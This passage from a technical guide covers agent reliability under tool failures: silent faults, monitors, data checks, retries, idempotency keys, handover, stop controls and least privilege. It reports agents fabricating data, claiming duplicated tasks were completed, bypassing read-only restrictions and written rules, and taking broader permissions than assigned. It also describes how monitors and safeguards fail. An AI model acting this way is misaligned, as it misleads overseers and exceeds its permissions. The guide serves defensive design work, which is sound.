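Better models could still help. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) includes cases in which part of the returned evidence is missing. A person who checked 60 of these cases could recover the answer, at least partly, in 68% of them. The strongest model on these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 28% of the full set. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the model got no credit for partial answers, but they suggest that models miss information a careful reader would use.

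Some wrong results contain no sign of the fault. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built a catalogue service that returned only a count of matching records. When the service ignored one of the search conditions, the count was wrong but looked normal. The agent could have detected the fault only by sending further queries, because a count doesn't show which conditions the service applied. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three recent OpenAI models in the study, gave a wrong answer in 89.4% of runs with faults.

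### Telling the agent to be careful

Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions takes almost no effort, so several groups have tried it. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was as expected. The models detected quiet faults in 59.6% of trials with the instruction and 60.6% without it. An earlier study, *Tools Fail* (2024), found that a short disclaimer helped, but its models only had to accept or reject a single result, whereas Kraishan's had to detect the problem during a longer task.

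Kaynar and colleagues instructed the agent to report when data was unavailable and never to state a value it hadn't obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the fault was a denied permission, but rose from 38% to 40% with truncated data. This makes sense, because an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows can't tell that it is breaking the instruction.

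Sethi and colleagues got a much larger effect by requiring the agent to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "FAILED" before each answer. False values and false excuses together fell from 14.10% of responses to 0.87%. The line is worth copying because a program can also read it and stop any answer marked "FAILED". But most of the unusable results in that study were easy to recognize, with garbled characters or an empty field. An agent that received only 1,000 of 2,350 rows, all normal-looking, would probably write "OK".

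Yang and colleagues also report that instructions to verify results reduced the use of corrupted values across all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the tools worked. Their models could often answer the question or do the arithmetic unaided, so they had something to compare the result with, but the lamp shop's agent has no independent knowledge of the stock. These experiments suggest that an instruction works only when the agent already has evidence of the fault, either in the result or from its own knowledge.

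Writing out reasoning before acting seems to reduce fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues had the same four agents act without this step, correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when data was truncated. This is consistent with Kraishan's result on reasoning models, because Kraishan compared different models, and the "ordinary" ones could still write a sentence or two before acting. The written reasoning is worth keeping, even though removing it would save time and money, but a model sold for its reasoning may not check data more carefully.

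### A monitor that reviews the answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) supported by ordinary code. After the first visible error in a run, the monitor reads each step and can send the agent a correction, such as advice to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its final answer, the answer goes through up to four stages:

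1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none of them appears there, it sends the answer back.
2. **Surfacing.** If the answer contains no value to check, for example "I have calculated the total", code asks the agent to state its result and checks again.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, code works it out again from the rows the agent retrieved and sends back an answer that doesn't match. This runs before the grounding stage can reject anything, because a correctly calculated total may not appear in any tool result.
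4. **Drift.** The second model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task, such as revenue for one region instead of all regions.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't have to ruin correct work. The researchers moved most of the checking into code after an early version failed. That version only asked the second model whether each answer was fabricated, and its 118 rejections included 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

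The table compares the monitor with the prompt experiments on the same tasks.

| Set-up | Correct, all faults | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, truncated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Monitor without the drift stage | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

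The monitor was the only one of these changes that clearly improved both correctness and honesty, and it worked better with the drift stage than without it. The full version helped the weakest agents most. Llama-3.1-8B went from 19% to 39% correct and DeepSeek-V4 from 68% to 74%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's correctness fell by 5.7 points and its fabrication by 6.9 points. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger model advising a weaker one. The monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps, and the study doesn't show whether using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent would have worked better for the same money, so a deployer should try that first.

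The monitor did little about truncated data because it intervenes after an error, and truncation doesn't produce one. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs assigned to this fault.

The four stages don't solve this either, because a wrong total in one of the study's own examples would pass all of them. An agent had to report total revenue from a file, but the read returned only half the rows. The agent answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. The answer contains a value, so the surfacing stage wouldn't change it. Recomputing the total from the rows the agent received also gives $32,000, which satisfies the grounding stage too. The agent has answered the right question, so there is no drift.

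### Checks where data enter

Catching this error requires comparing the rows with something outside them. Kraishan recommends validating a value when it enters the text the agent reads, before the agent relies on it. The harness can do this with ordinary code, so the check doesn't depend on the agent's attention.

Suppose the revenue file has 12 rows, of which the agent received 6. Here is how some common checks would perform:

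| Check | Catches the $32,000 error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format: every row has a date and an amount | No | The six rows are well formed. |
| Range: each amount is between $0 and $20,000 | No | The six amounts are genuine. |
| A second read with the same tool | No | The fault persists, so the same six rows return. |
| Age: the file changed today | No | The file is current and only the read was cut short. |
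| Last date: the rows run to the end of the month | Sometimes | It works if the rows are in date order and the later ones are missing. |
| Usual total: within 20% of recent months | Sometimes | It works if revenue is normally close to $48,750, but not if it varies a lot. |
| Expected count: 12 rows | Yes | Only 6 arrived. |
| Control total stored with the file: $48,750 | Yes | The rows add up to $32,000. |
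| Second source: the payment company's total | Yes | It works unless that report comes from the same truncated read. |

The expected count has to come from a source other than the result. If the harness compares the number of rows it received with a "total" the tool calculated from the same rows, both numbers will be 6. A separate count query to the database would return 12. Once the check has failed, the agent also shouldn't estimate the missing part. Because half the rows are missing, it might double the total to $64,000, which would be $15,250 too high instead of $16,750 too low.

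Each kind of check suits different faults. In the lamp shop:

- **Counts** catch missing records. They would have stopped the recall mailing at 1,000 of 2,350 orders.
- **Ranges** catch impossible values, such as a refund larger than the price of the order. A stock count of 3 instead of 0 passes.
- **Timestamps** catch stale data, provided the time refers to the data and not to the reply. The shop might refuse any stock count more than two hours old.
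- **Totals** catch changes inside a list. If the items in an order add up to $50 and the order total is $70, one of them is wrong.
- **A second source** catches plausible errors that nothing else will. If the order record has a price of $70, the payment service still knows that the customer paid $50.

Checking counts deserves priority because missing data are so common. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures in tools connected to 15 scientific databases, and missing data or fields were the most frequent kind. They tested cases that already looked suspicious in the documentation, so the number isn't a failure rate. The results still show where to look, since 52 of the failures arose in the databases' own interfaces and 25 in the code that connected them to the agent.

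### Checks that need no known answer

Often the harness has no expected count to compare with. Dip and colleagues get around this by sending extra queries whose answers must fit together. Suppose the shop's agent wants to know how many orders for the recalled lamp went to France. The harness also requests the number that went elsewhere and the number overall:

**orders to France + orders to other countries = all orders for the lamp**

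If the true numbers are 140, 2,210 and 2,350, a working service passes because the first two add up to the third. If the agent misspells the name of the country filter and the service ignores the filter, a fault that *SilentProbe* (2026) calls a silent drop, all three queries return 2,350. Since 2,350 + 2,350 is not 2,350, the harness can detect that the service didn't answer the question, even without having the right answer. Each condition requires two extra queries.

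A simpler test is to change the filter from France to Germany. If the count stays the same, the service is probably ignoring the filter. For a list of records, the harness can check that every record has the requested country and that none appears twice. It can also check each input name against the service's published list and reject unknown names before sending the request.

Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 returned at least one wrong result with no error. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. They could test how 14 of the databases handled an overlong page, and six cut it short without reporting an error.

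The country check can still raise a false alarm. An order with no country recorded might belong to neither group, making the sum too low, or a new order might arrive between two queries. The check also misses faults that affect all the queries consistently. If the service matches "Niger" to Nigeria as well, because the name begins with the same letters, and excludes both countries from the opposite query, the two counts will still add up to the total.

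Where no such rule exists, a program can learn what normal results look like. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) extracted patterns that held across all results from fault-free runs, such as prices above zero, a fixed set of order statuses, or a start date before an end date. In an audit on difficult tasks, their checks flagged 79.6% of wrong results that raised no error and 1.39% of good results. Detection fell to 46% on faults modelled on real incidents, including Wu's cached error page, when those faults broke kinds of patterns the program wasn't built to learn. Deployers should therefore use learned checks to supplement rules written by people.

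### Warning the agent or withholding the result

When a check fails, the harness can pass the result on with a warning or remove it. Dip and colleagues tested both options with seven open models on their catalogue service.

| What the harness does when the count fails the check | Wrong answers, with faults | Correct answers, without faults |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Adds a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
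| Adds a warning and permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Warned agents mostly reported the count anyway. Telling them that they could decline to answer helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. A warning alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but its accuracy on tasks without faults also dropped, from 98.6% to 77.8%. Withholding the count eliminated its wrong answers without reducing its accuracy.

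Withholding results also reduces the number of correct answers. With the check, the agents found a correct answer in only 2.4% of faulty runs, compared with 16.4% without it, because they usually reported that the count couldn't be determined. On six further kinds of fault that the researchers devised later, the harness on its own cut wrong results from 61.1% to 24.5% but also cut correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%. Having the harness repair the value is riskier still. On the same faults, an automatic recount produced more correct numbers but labelled 49 wrong ones as verified.

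The agent does much better if the harness can explain what to do next. Dip and colleagues also gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real databases. When the harness rejected the misnamed filter and, for most services, listed the valid ones, correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Panthi and Abdelfattah only ever warned the agent, yet completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% on a benchmark from Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, whose tasks offer alternative tools. The gain disappeared when they removed the list of alternatives from the warning. For the revenue file, the harness could replace the six rows with this:

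*The read returned 6 of 12 rows, so the result is incomplete and has been withheld. Do not report a total. Read rows 7 to 12 separately, or report that the total is unavailable.*

Whether to withhold a result also depends on how often the check is wrong. If learned checks performed on the shop's 3,000 weekly calls as they did in Panthi and Abdelfattah's audit, they would catch 8 of the 10 quiet faults and raise about 42 false alarms. If the harness withheld all 50 results and a clerk spent $3 of time on each, that would cost $150. The agent would mishandle about 60% of the two remaining faults, at $50 each, which adds $60. The total of $210 is only $90 less than the $300 the shop loses without checks, and if the false-alarm rate doubled, the checks would lose money. Checks on row counts or control totals raise far fewer false alarms, so the shop can withhold every result they flag. When a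 learned check flags a result, the shop should withhold it only where a mistake would cost much more than $50, and add a warning elsewhere.

None of these checks will catch a wrong value that is the same in every source the harness can read. If a warehouse worker enters 3 lamps instead of 0, the stock tool will return 3 with a normal timestamp, and any report drawn from the same database will also show 3. Only someone who checks the shelf will discover the mistake.

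## Retrying, giving up and handing over to a person

A quiet fault triggers no retry unless a check catches it. Once a fault is visible, the agent or the harness must repeat the call, try another route or stop. The choice matters most for calls that change something, because repeating one can duplicate its effect, such as making a second payment after a brief timeout.

### What to do for each kind of fault

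| What came back | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout or server error on a call that only reads | Retry after a delay, up to three attempts in all | Use an approved alternative |
| A rate limit | Wait as long as the service asks, then retry | Postpone the task or hand it over |
| A rejected input | Correct the input and send it once more | Report the error |
| A denied permission | Do not retry | Report which permission is missing |
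| A withdrawn tool or a long outage | Use an approved alternative | Report which information is missing |
| A timeout or server error on a call that changes something | Retry only with the original idempotency key (explained below); without one, check whether the action happened | Hand over, with the outcome marked as unknown |

An approved alternative is one that the deployer listed in advance, such as a second stock service. A credential that the agent happens to find in a file doesn't count, as the PocketOS deletion shows. Repeating a denied request is pointless because the service will deny it again, and trying to get around the denial is worse. If there is no approved alternative, the agent should report exactly what is missing. A clerk can act on "The stock count is unavailable, so I have not promised a replacement", but not on "something went wrong".

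The delays between retries should grow, for example from one second to two and then four, to give a failing service time to recover. They should also be partly random. If 200 tasks are waiting when the stock service restarts and all retry after exactly four seconds, the service gets 200 calls at once and may go down again. If each task waits a random time of up to four seconds, the service gets about 50 calls a second.

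Three attempts are usually enough for a brief fault. If 2% of calls fail at random, all three attempts fail only 8 times in a million (0.02^3). Three failures in a row are therefore much more likely to come from an outage than from bad luck, and a fourth attempt a few seconds later probably won't help.

### Timeouts that may have succeeded

A payment request times out when no reply arrives in time, and the agent gets the same error whatever the reason. The network may have lost the request, so nobody got paid. The service may have made the payment, but the network lost the reply. Or the service may still be processing the payment and finish it a minute later.

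Suppose a company sends 10,000 payments and 300 of them (3%) time out, but half of those 300 went through. An agent that retries all 300 without checking which went through will pay 150 people twice, but if it retries none, the other 150 will be left unpaid.

An agent can avoid duplicate payments by checking the payment record before it retries, provided the record is up to date. If 150 of 300 payments have completed but 30 of those aren't in the record yet, the agent will resend 180 payments, and 30 of them will be duplicates.

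*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action. Nine recent models worked with six simulated services, such as billing and email, and a program compared the results with a hidden record of every action that had taken effect. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. The choice of model matters in this second case, since Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated the action in 68% of runs, but even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 25%.

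Checking before a retry can't rule out duplicate actions. To finish the job whenever the network loses the first request, an agent must eventually send a second. If the first request was delayed long enough rather than lost, it will take effect after the agent has checked and sent the second. Li proves this formally. Waiting before the check helps only if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes handled 99% of runs correctly. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced correct results in only 84% of runs.

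An unreliable way to check whether an action went through can be worse than none. After a fault, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions they could look up, but 13% of those they couldn't, because without a lookup they usually asked a person.

Stating in the task that each action must happen exactly once is a simple precaution. All of Li's tasks originally ended with such a sentence. Removing it raised duplicates from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress.

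### How an idempotency key prevents duplicates

An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the receiver recognise and ignore a repeat. For the refund on order 4417, it works like this:

1. The harness creates a key, `refund-4417-lamp-1`, and saves it with the request.
2. It sends both to the payment service, which pays $50 and stores its confirmation under that key. The network loses the reply.
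3. After the timeout, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service finds the key in its records, pays nothing and returns the stored confirmation.

In the earlier example, the company can now retry all 300 payments. The service makes the 150 missing ones and returns the original confirmation for the rest. Retrying a payment that is still in progress won't duplicate it, because the service already has its key.

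Li tested keys by adding support for them to every action that needed one and changing nothing else. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs with faults, although only the tool descriptions mentioned keys. The table shows the average duplicate rate for four models.

| Fault | Few tools accept keys | All such tools accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
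| The request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

In the last row, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check anything. Only a key sent with the first request can prevent that duplicate.

An idempotency key works only if the service receiving it uses it to detect repeats. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified only if the original request has definitely ended without effect or the service guarantees to ignore a repeat with the same key. A lookup that returns "not found" does not establish either condition.

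The guarantee can also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for company tools, recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default. If a payment times out on Friday and a clerk resumes the task on Monday, the old key won't prevent a second payment. A deployer should also check whether the key is required. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a protocol that requires a key for checkout requests through its ordinary web interface but not through MCP.

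### How an agent can defeat the key

Most of the remaining duplicates occur because the model, rather than the harness, manages the key. In Li's tests with delayed requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries and created no duplicates. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries created a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the original, and both created a duplicate.

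A model can also pick the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, the prompt sometimes displayed a second, invalid key next to the valid one. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, completed the retry with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covered four tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. Keeping old keys out of the text the model reads would prevent it.

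Rewording a request before retrying it can cause the action to be repeated if the key depends on the wording. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time window. If the agent changes the note on a refund from "lamp broken" to "broken lamp", the key changes and the shop pays twice. A retry in the next time window has the same effect.

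The design in *Agent-First Tool API* computes the key only from selected fields. The lamp shop could use the ticket number, the order number and the item, which stay the same however the agent words the note. The harness should also resend the saved request unchanged, because some services, including Stripe, reject a repeated key if the other details differ from those in the first request.

Restarting the agent from a saved state can also make the key fail. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank, then restored it to a state saved just before the transfer. The agent generated a new reference number for the same transfer, so the bank treated it as a new transaction. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. The test used one model, Qwen3-32B, but the cause is general. A restored agent writes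 its request again, and even with the model's randomness set to zero, rounding in the hardware can change what it writes.

Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed a tool call would take effect only once. They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log and, if it means the same as a logged request, return the recorded result. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, gives similar advice but bases it on their work. Zheng and colleagues haven't built the system, and the second model could misjudge a match. A key based on the ticket, order and item avoids that risk, because the restarted agent's refund gets the same key as the first.

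### Nested retries and circuit breakers

The software around an agent often retries too. Suppose the payment company's client program makes up to three attempts, the harness runs that program up to three times, and the model tries the refund up to three times. A single refund can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If each call takes ten seconds to time out, the task spends four and a half minutes on a service that is down. Fifty such tasks would send the service 1,350 calls instead of 50.

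Only one layer should retry a call, and if the call changes something, it should be the layer that holds the key. Retries inside the client program are particularly risky because they are hidden from the model. When Li added such retries without keys, modelled on common default settings, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A deployer should turn off the client's automatic retries for any action without a key.

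A circuit breaker is code that suspends calls to a failing service. It normally lets calls through and counts failures. After, say, five failures in a row, it blocks calls for a minute and immediately returns an error to any agent that tries to make one. Then it lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker goes back to letting calls through, and if it fails, the breaker blocks them for another minute.

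The breaker has to count failures across all tasks, since each agent has a record of only its own. At a company that handles 1,000 tasks an hour, a 200-minute outage affects about 3,300 tasks. Three attempts per task would produce about 10,000 useless calls. A breaker that allows one trial call a minute would cut that to about 200. The lamp shop would gain little, because only about 20 of its tasks run during an outage of that length.

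The circuit breaker should count timeouts and server errors but not rejected inputs. Otherwise, one agent that keeps sending invalid inputs could cut off all the others from a working service. The breaker's error message should name the approved alternative or direct the agent to a person. Somebody still has to find out what happened to any payment that timed out before the breaker tripped.

### Caps on steps, time and money

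Even with good retry rules, an agent can keep trying new approaches indefinitely. The harness should cap the calls, elapsed time and computing cost of each task. The shop can set these caps from its logs. If 99% of successful tasks finish within 8 calls and two minutes, caps of 15 calls and five minutes will interrupt very few tasks that would have succeeded.

The caps should carry over when an agent restarts, because otherwise each restart gives it a fresh allowance. The harness also shouldn't cut the agent off in the middle of a refund. It can reserve the last two or three calls to check the status of unfinished actions and prepare the handover.

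### Self-healing orchestration

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that automatically classifies each fault, chooses a matching response (such as correcting an input or fetching fresh data) and verifies the result. Each task has limits on retries, new plans, substitute tools, time and cost, and failed attempts count towards these limits.

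They tested it on 100 invented tasks with simulated tools and, in the main experiment, simulated model behaviour. It completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for plain retries and 70.1% with no recovery. Those averages include many runs in which no fault occurred. Among runs with a timeout, it completed 79.3% and plain retries completed 62.9%. A separate experiment gave each method the same number of recovery attempts:

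| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| New plan each time | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Response matched to the fault | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

The main benefit was fewer attempts. One matched response did about as well as two plain retries, and three matched responses did as well as five plain retries. This would help where attempts are slow or expensive.

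The results may not carry over to real systems. Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the rules for fixing them, which favours their method. But the simulator also favoured plain retries, because it drew faults independently for each attempt. A plain retry fixed 73% of stale-data cases, whereas a real cache would often return the same stale data again. When a live model ran 15 of the tasks, all three recovery methods completed every run, so there is no evidence yet that their method works better with a real model. The simulated tools also only looked things up or calculated, so repeating a call was harmless. For purchases and other irreversible actions, Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend idempotency checks and possibly a person's confirmation.

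### Training a model to recover

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself to recover from failures. They inserted failures into records of agents using tools, had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, and trained four open models on more than 50,000 of these examples. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and carries out the response recorded for it. The table shows the share of failures from which each model recovered.

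| Model | Before training | PALADIN without the lookup | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

The lookup accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gain. For comparison, Vuddanti and colleagues imitated a rival method, CRITIC, by giving an agent access to recovery advice 70% of the time. With this imitation, Gemma recovered from 76% of failures. A deployer who can't train a model may therefore get much of the benefit by putting the recommended action in the error message.

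These figures need independent confirmation, because GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results. The recovery rates given for unfamiliar errors are identical to those in the main test. This looks like a reporting mistake, so it is unclear how well the training generalises. Even after training, Gemma falsely claimed success after about 17% of failures, down from 71%. The four models are weak by current standards, and a stronger model would probably start with a higher recovery rate and gain less.

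### When to call a person

The agent should hand over when the expected cost of its going on alone exceeds the cost of a person's time:

**chance of a mistake × damage from it > cost of a handover**

If a clerk's time costs $3 per case, handing over a $50 refund is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake exceeds 6%. For a $5,000 refund, the threshold is 0.06%. If a refund request times out and the agent has no idempotency key and no reliable way to check whether the payment went through, the chance that a retry will duplicate it may be near 50%, so the shop should hand a refund of either size to the clerk.

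Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), written partly by employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, recommends monitoring that can halt an agent or call a person. The strictness of the monitoring should depend on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and how much freedom the agent has. The report counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and deployers can easily overlook the messages.

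According to the report, badly tuned monitoring can also overwhelm the people it alerts. Reviewing the agent's 800 or so mistaken complaints each week, at six minutes apiece, would take a clerk at the lamp shop about 80 hours.

The harness should make the decision where it can, because agents often fail to detect that something has gone wrong. In 90% of Li's runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and it usually listed nothing as uncertain. If a payment request goes out and no confirmation comes back, the harness can mark the outcome as unknown, whatever the agent reports.

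Designers should be careful about what a safeguard tells the model. One of Li's safeguards included a message saying it would check before any repeat. In runs with delayed requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked for help 3% of the time instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the safeguard couldn't detect a request in progress either.

### What the handover must contain

The clerk needs enough information to finish the task without repeating anything. For the timed-out refund, the message might be:

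```
case:       order 4417, lamp arrived broken
done:       order checked 10:02; stock checked 10:02 (0 lamps)
unknown:    $50 refund sent 10:03, key refund-4417-lamp-1.
            Timed out. Status lookup also failed at 10:04.
not done:   email to the customer
do not:     send a refund under a new key
next step:  ask the payment company about the key above
reply by:   16:00 today (the key expires tomorrow at 10:03)
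```

The "unknown" line is the most important, because a clerk who sees only "refund failed" will probably send a second refund. The harness should fill in the facts from its log of requests and replies, and the agent can add a short explanation, marked as its own.

That requires a complete log, which a deployer can't take for granted. Partnership on AI's later report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* finds that current frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that mature monitoring systems don't yet exist for the number of agents companies are deploying. The shop should run a task in staging, cut the connection during a refund, and check whether a clerk can tell from the log what happened.

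### Leaving a half-finished task safe

The clerk may not read the message for several hours, and the harness should keep the situation from getting worse in the meantime. It should mark order 4417 as "refund pending" and block further refunds on it, so that another agent or a clerk who hasn't seen the message doesn't pay again. It should also cancel any later steps that depend on the refund, especially an email confirming it. If the agent has reserved a replacement lamp, the reservation needs an expiry time, or the lamp may sit unsold for weeks.

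The order of steps also affects what an interruption leaves behind. If an agent emails a customer about her refund and is interrupted before sending the money, she may be left with a false promise. The agent should therefore run its checks first, then make the payment, then send the message. Whether to undo completed steps is a separate decision, and the harness shouldn't start undoing a payment until the payment's outcome is known.

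A handover also needs a named recipient and a deadline, such as 16:00. If nobody answers by then, the case should go to a second person, and the agent shouldn't treat the silence as permission to retry.

### Stopping an agent from outside

A person also needs to be able to stop an agent that hasn't asked for help. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms offered only a way to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment.

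The Index describes documentation as of the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments, so a product may have a stop control that its documents don't mention. A buyer should ask the supplier to demonstrate one.

A control that stops every task is a poor substitute for one that stops a single task. If one of 30 running tasks is sending wrong refunds, shutting down all 30 can leave the clerks with 29 more half-finished cases, so people may hesitate to use the control.

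The stop control should make the harness refuse further tool calls, because a typed instruction to stop is more text for the model to interpret. The control can't recall a request already sent, so pressing it should also produce a handover that lists any action still awaiting confirmation. The shop can test this in staging by stopping an agent just after it sends a refund request, then checking that no further calls go out and that the handover lists the refund.

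## Limiting what the agent can reach and change

A stop control helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Limits on what an agent can reach don't depend on anyone watching. The deployer has to set these limits in the systems that receive the agent's requests, because a written instruction to the agent makes a mistake less likely but doesn't limit the damage if one happens.

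### Why an instruction is not a limit

Suppose the lamp shop's instructions to its agent include "Never refund more than $50." Including that sentence in the model's input makes a larger refund less likely, but the payment service never receives it and will pay the amount in any valid request. If the service itself rejects refunds above $50 from the agent's credential, a larger refund will fail even if the agent misreads the order, overlooks the rule or decides that this customer is an exception.

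*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested coding agents on a project with a read-only file. Without a written rule, the agents bypassed the restriction in 87% to 94% of trials, though some may have treated the error as a broken setting. After the researchers added a rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the restriction entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 trials. In one of those trials, its output called the rule a "hard constraint", and it then tried several ways around it.

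The rule was worth writing because it took only a sentence or two and stopped two of the three models. However, 100 trials can't rule out rare violations, and the rule doesn't change how much damage a violation does. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* likewise distinguishes training and instructions, which shape what an agent tends to do, from the environment, which determines what it can do.

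The read-only setting was a weak limit too, because the agent could remove it with one command. A permission limits the damage only if the agent can't change it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises companies to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

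Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes what a platform lets an agent do from what the agent has been assigned to do, and observes that the first is often far broader. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents went beyond their assignment in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Some of the benchmark's tasks include deliberate pressure or attacks, so these aren't rates for ordinary work. But every combination had the problem, so a deployer should assume that the agent will sometimes use any permission it has.

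### Read-only access by default

Most of the shop agent's calls only look something up. If its login to the order database can read but not write, the agent can't delete or alter an order by mistake. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production.

The drawback is that somebody has to build a narrow tool for each change the agent does need to make, such as `mark_order_refunded`. Access can also be set somewhere between read-only and full write access. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. Even without deletion, an agent may still be able to ruin a file by overwriting it.

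A common mistake is to restrict a tool's description but not the login it uses. A tool described as "looks up orders" will still run a deletion if it accepts any database command and connects with a full-access login. The shop can check for this by trying to change a record in staging with the agent's own login. Even with read-only access, the agent could copy customers' addresses into an email, so it shouldn't be able to read data it doesn't need.

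### Credentials for one task, one resource and one operation

When a ticket for order 4417 opens, the harness could request a credential that can only refund that order and expires in ten minutes. If the agent confuses the order with another, the payment service rejects the request. If the credential ends up in a log, no one can use it after it expires. The Directorate recommends replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds that an agent delegating work should pass on less authority than it holds.

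Short-lived credentials need a service to issue them, and they can expire in the middle of a task. The harness should renew them, because an agent that gets a login error may look for another credential.

People often choose broad permissions for convenience, and agents do the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case where an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. An automatic check blocked the request. Another mistake is to check permissions only at start-up, because the system then keeps accepting a credential after somebody has withdrawn it. The shop should therefore test an old credential after closing a ticket.

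Some suppliers don't offer narrow credentials. A small program outside the agent's reach can then hold the broad credential and check each request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a program for code repositories. The agent logs in to it with a limited credential, and the program attaches the real one only after checking, for instance, that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of the code. The lamp shop could build a program that accepts only refund requests. It would need careful testing, since Anthropic found that its standard isolation software held up well but a filter it had written itself failed.

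### Separate accounts for staging and production

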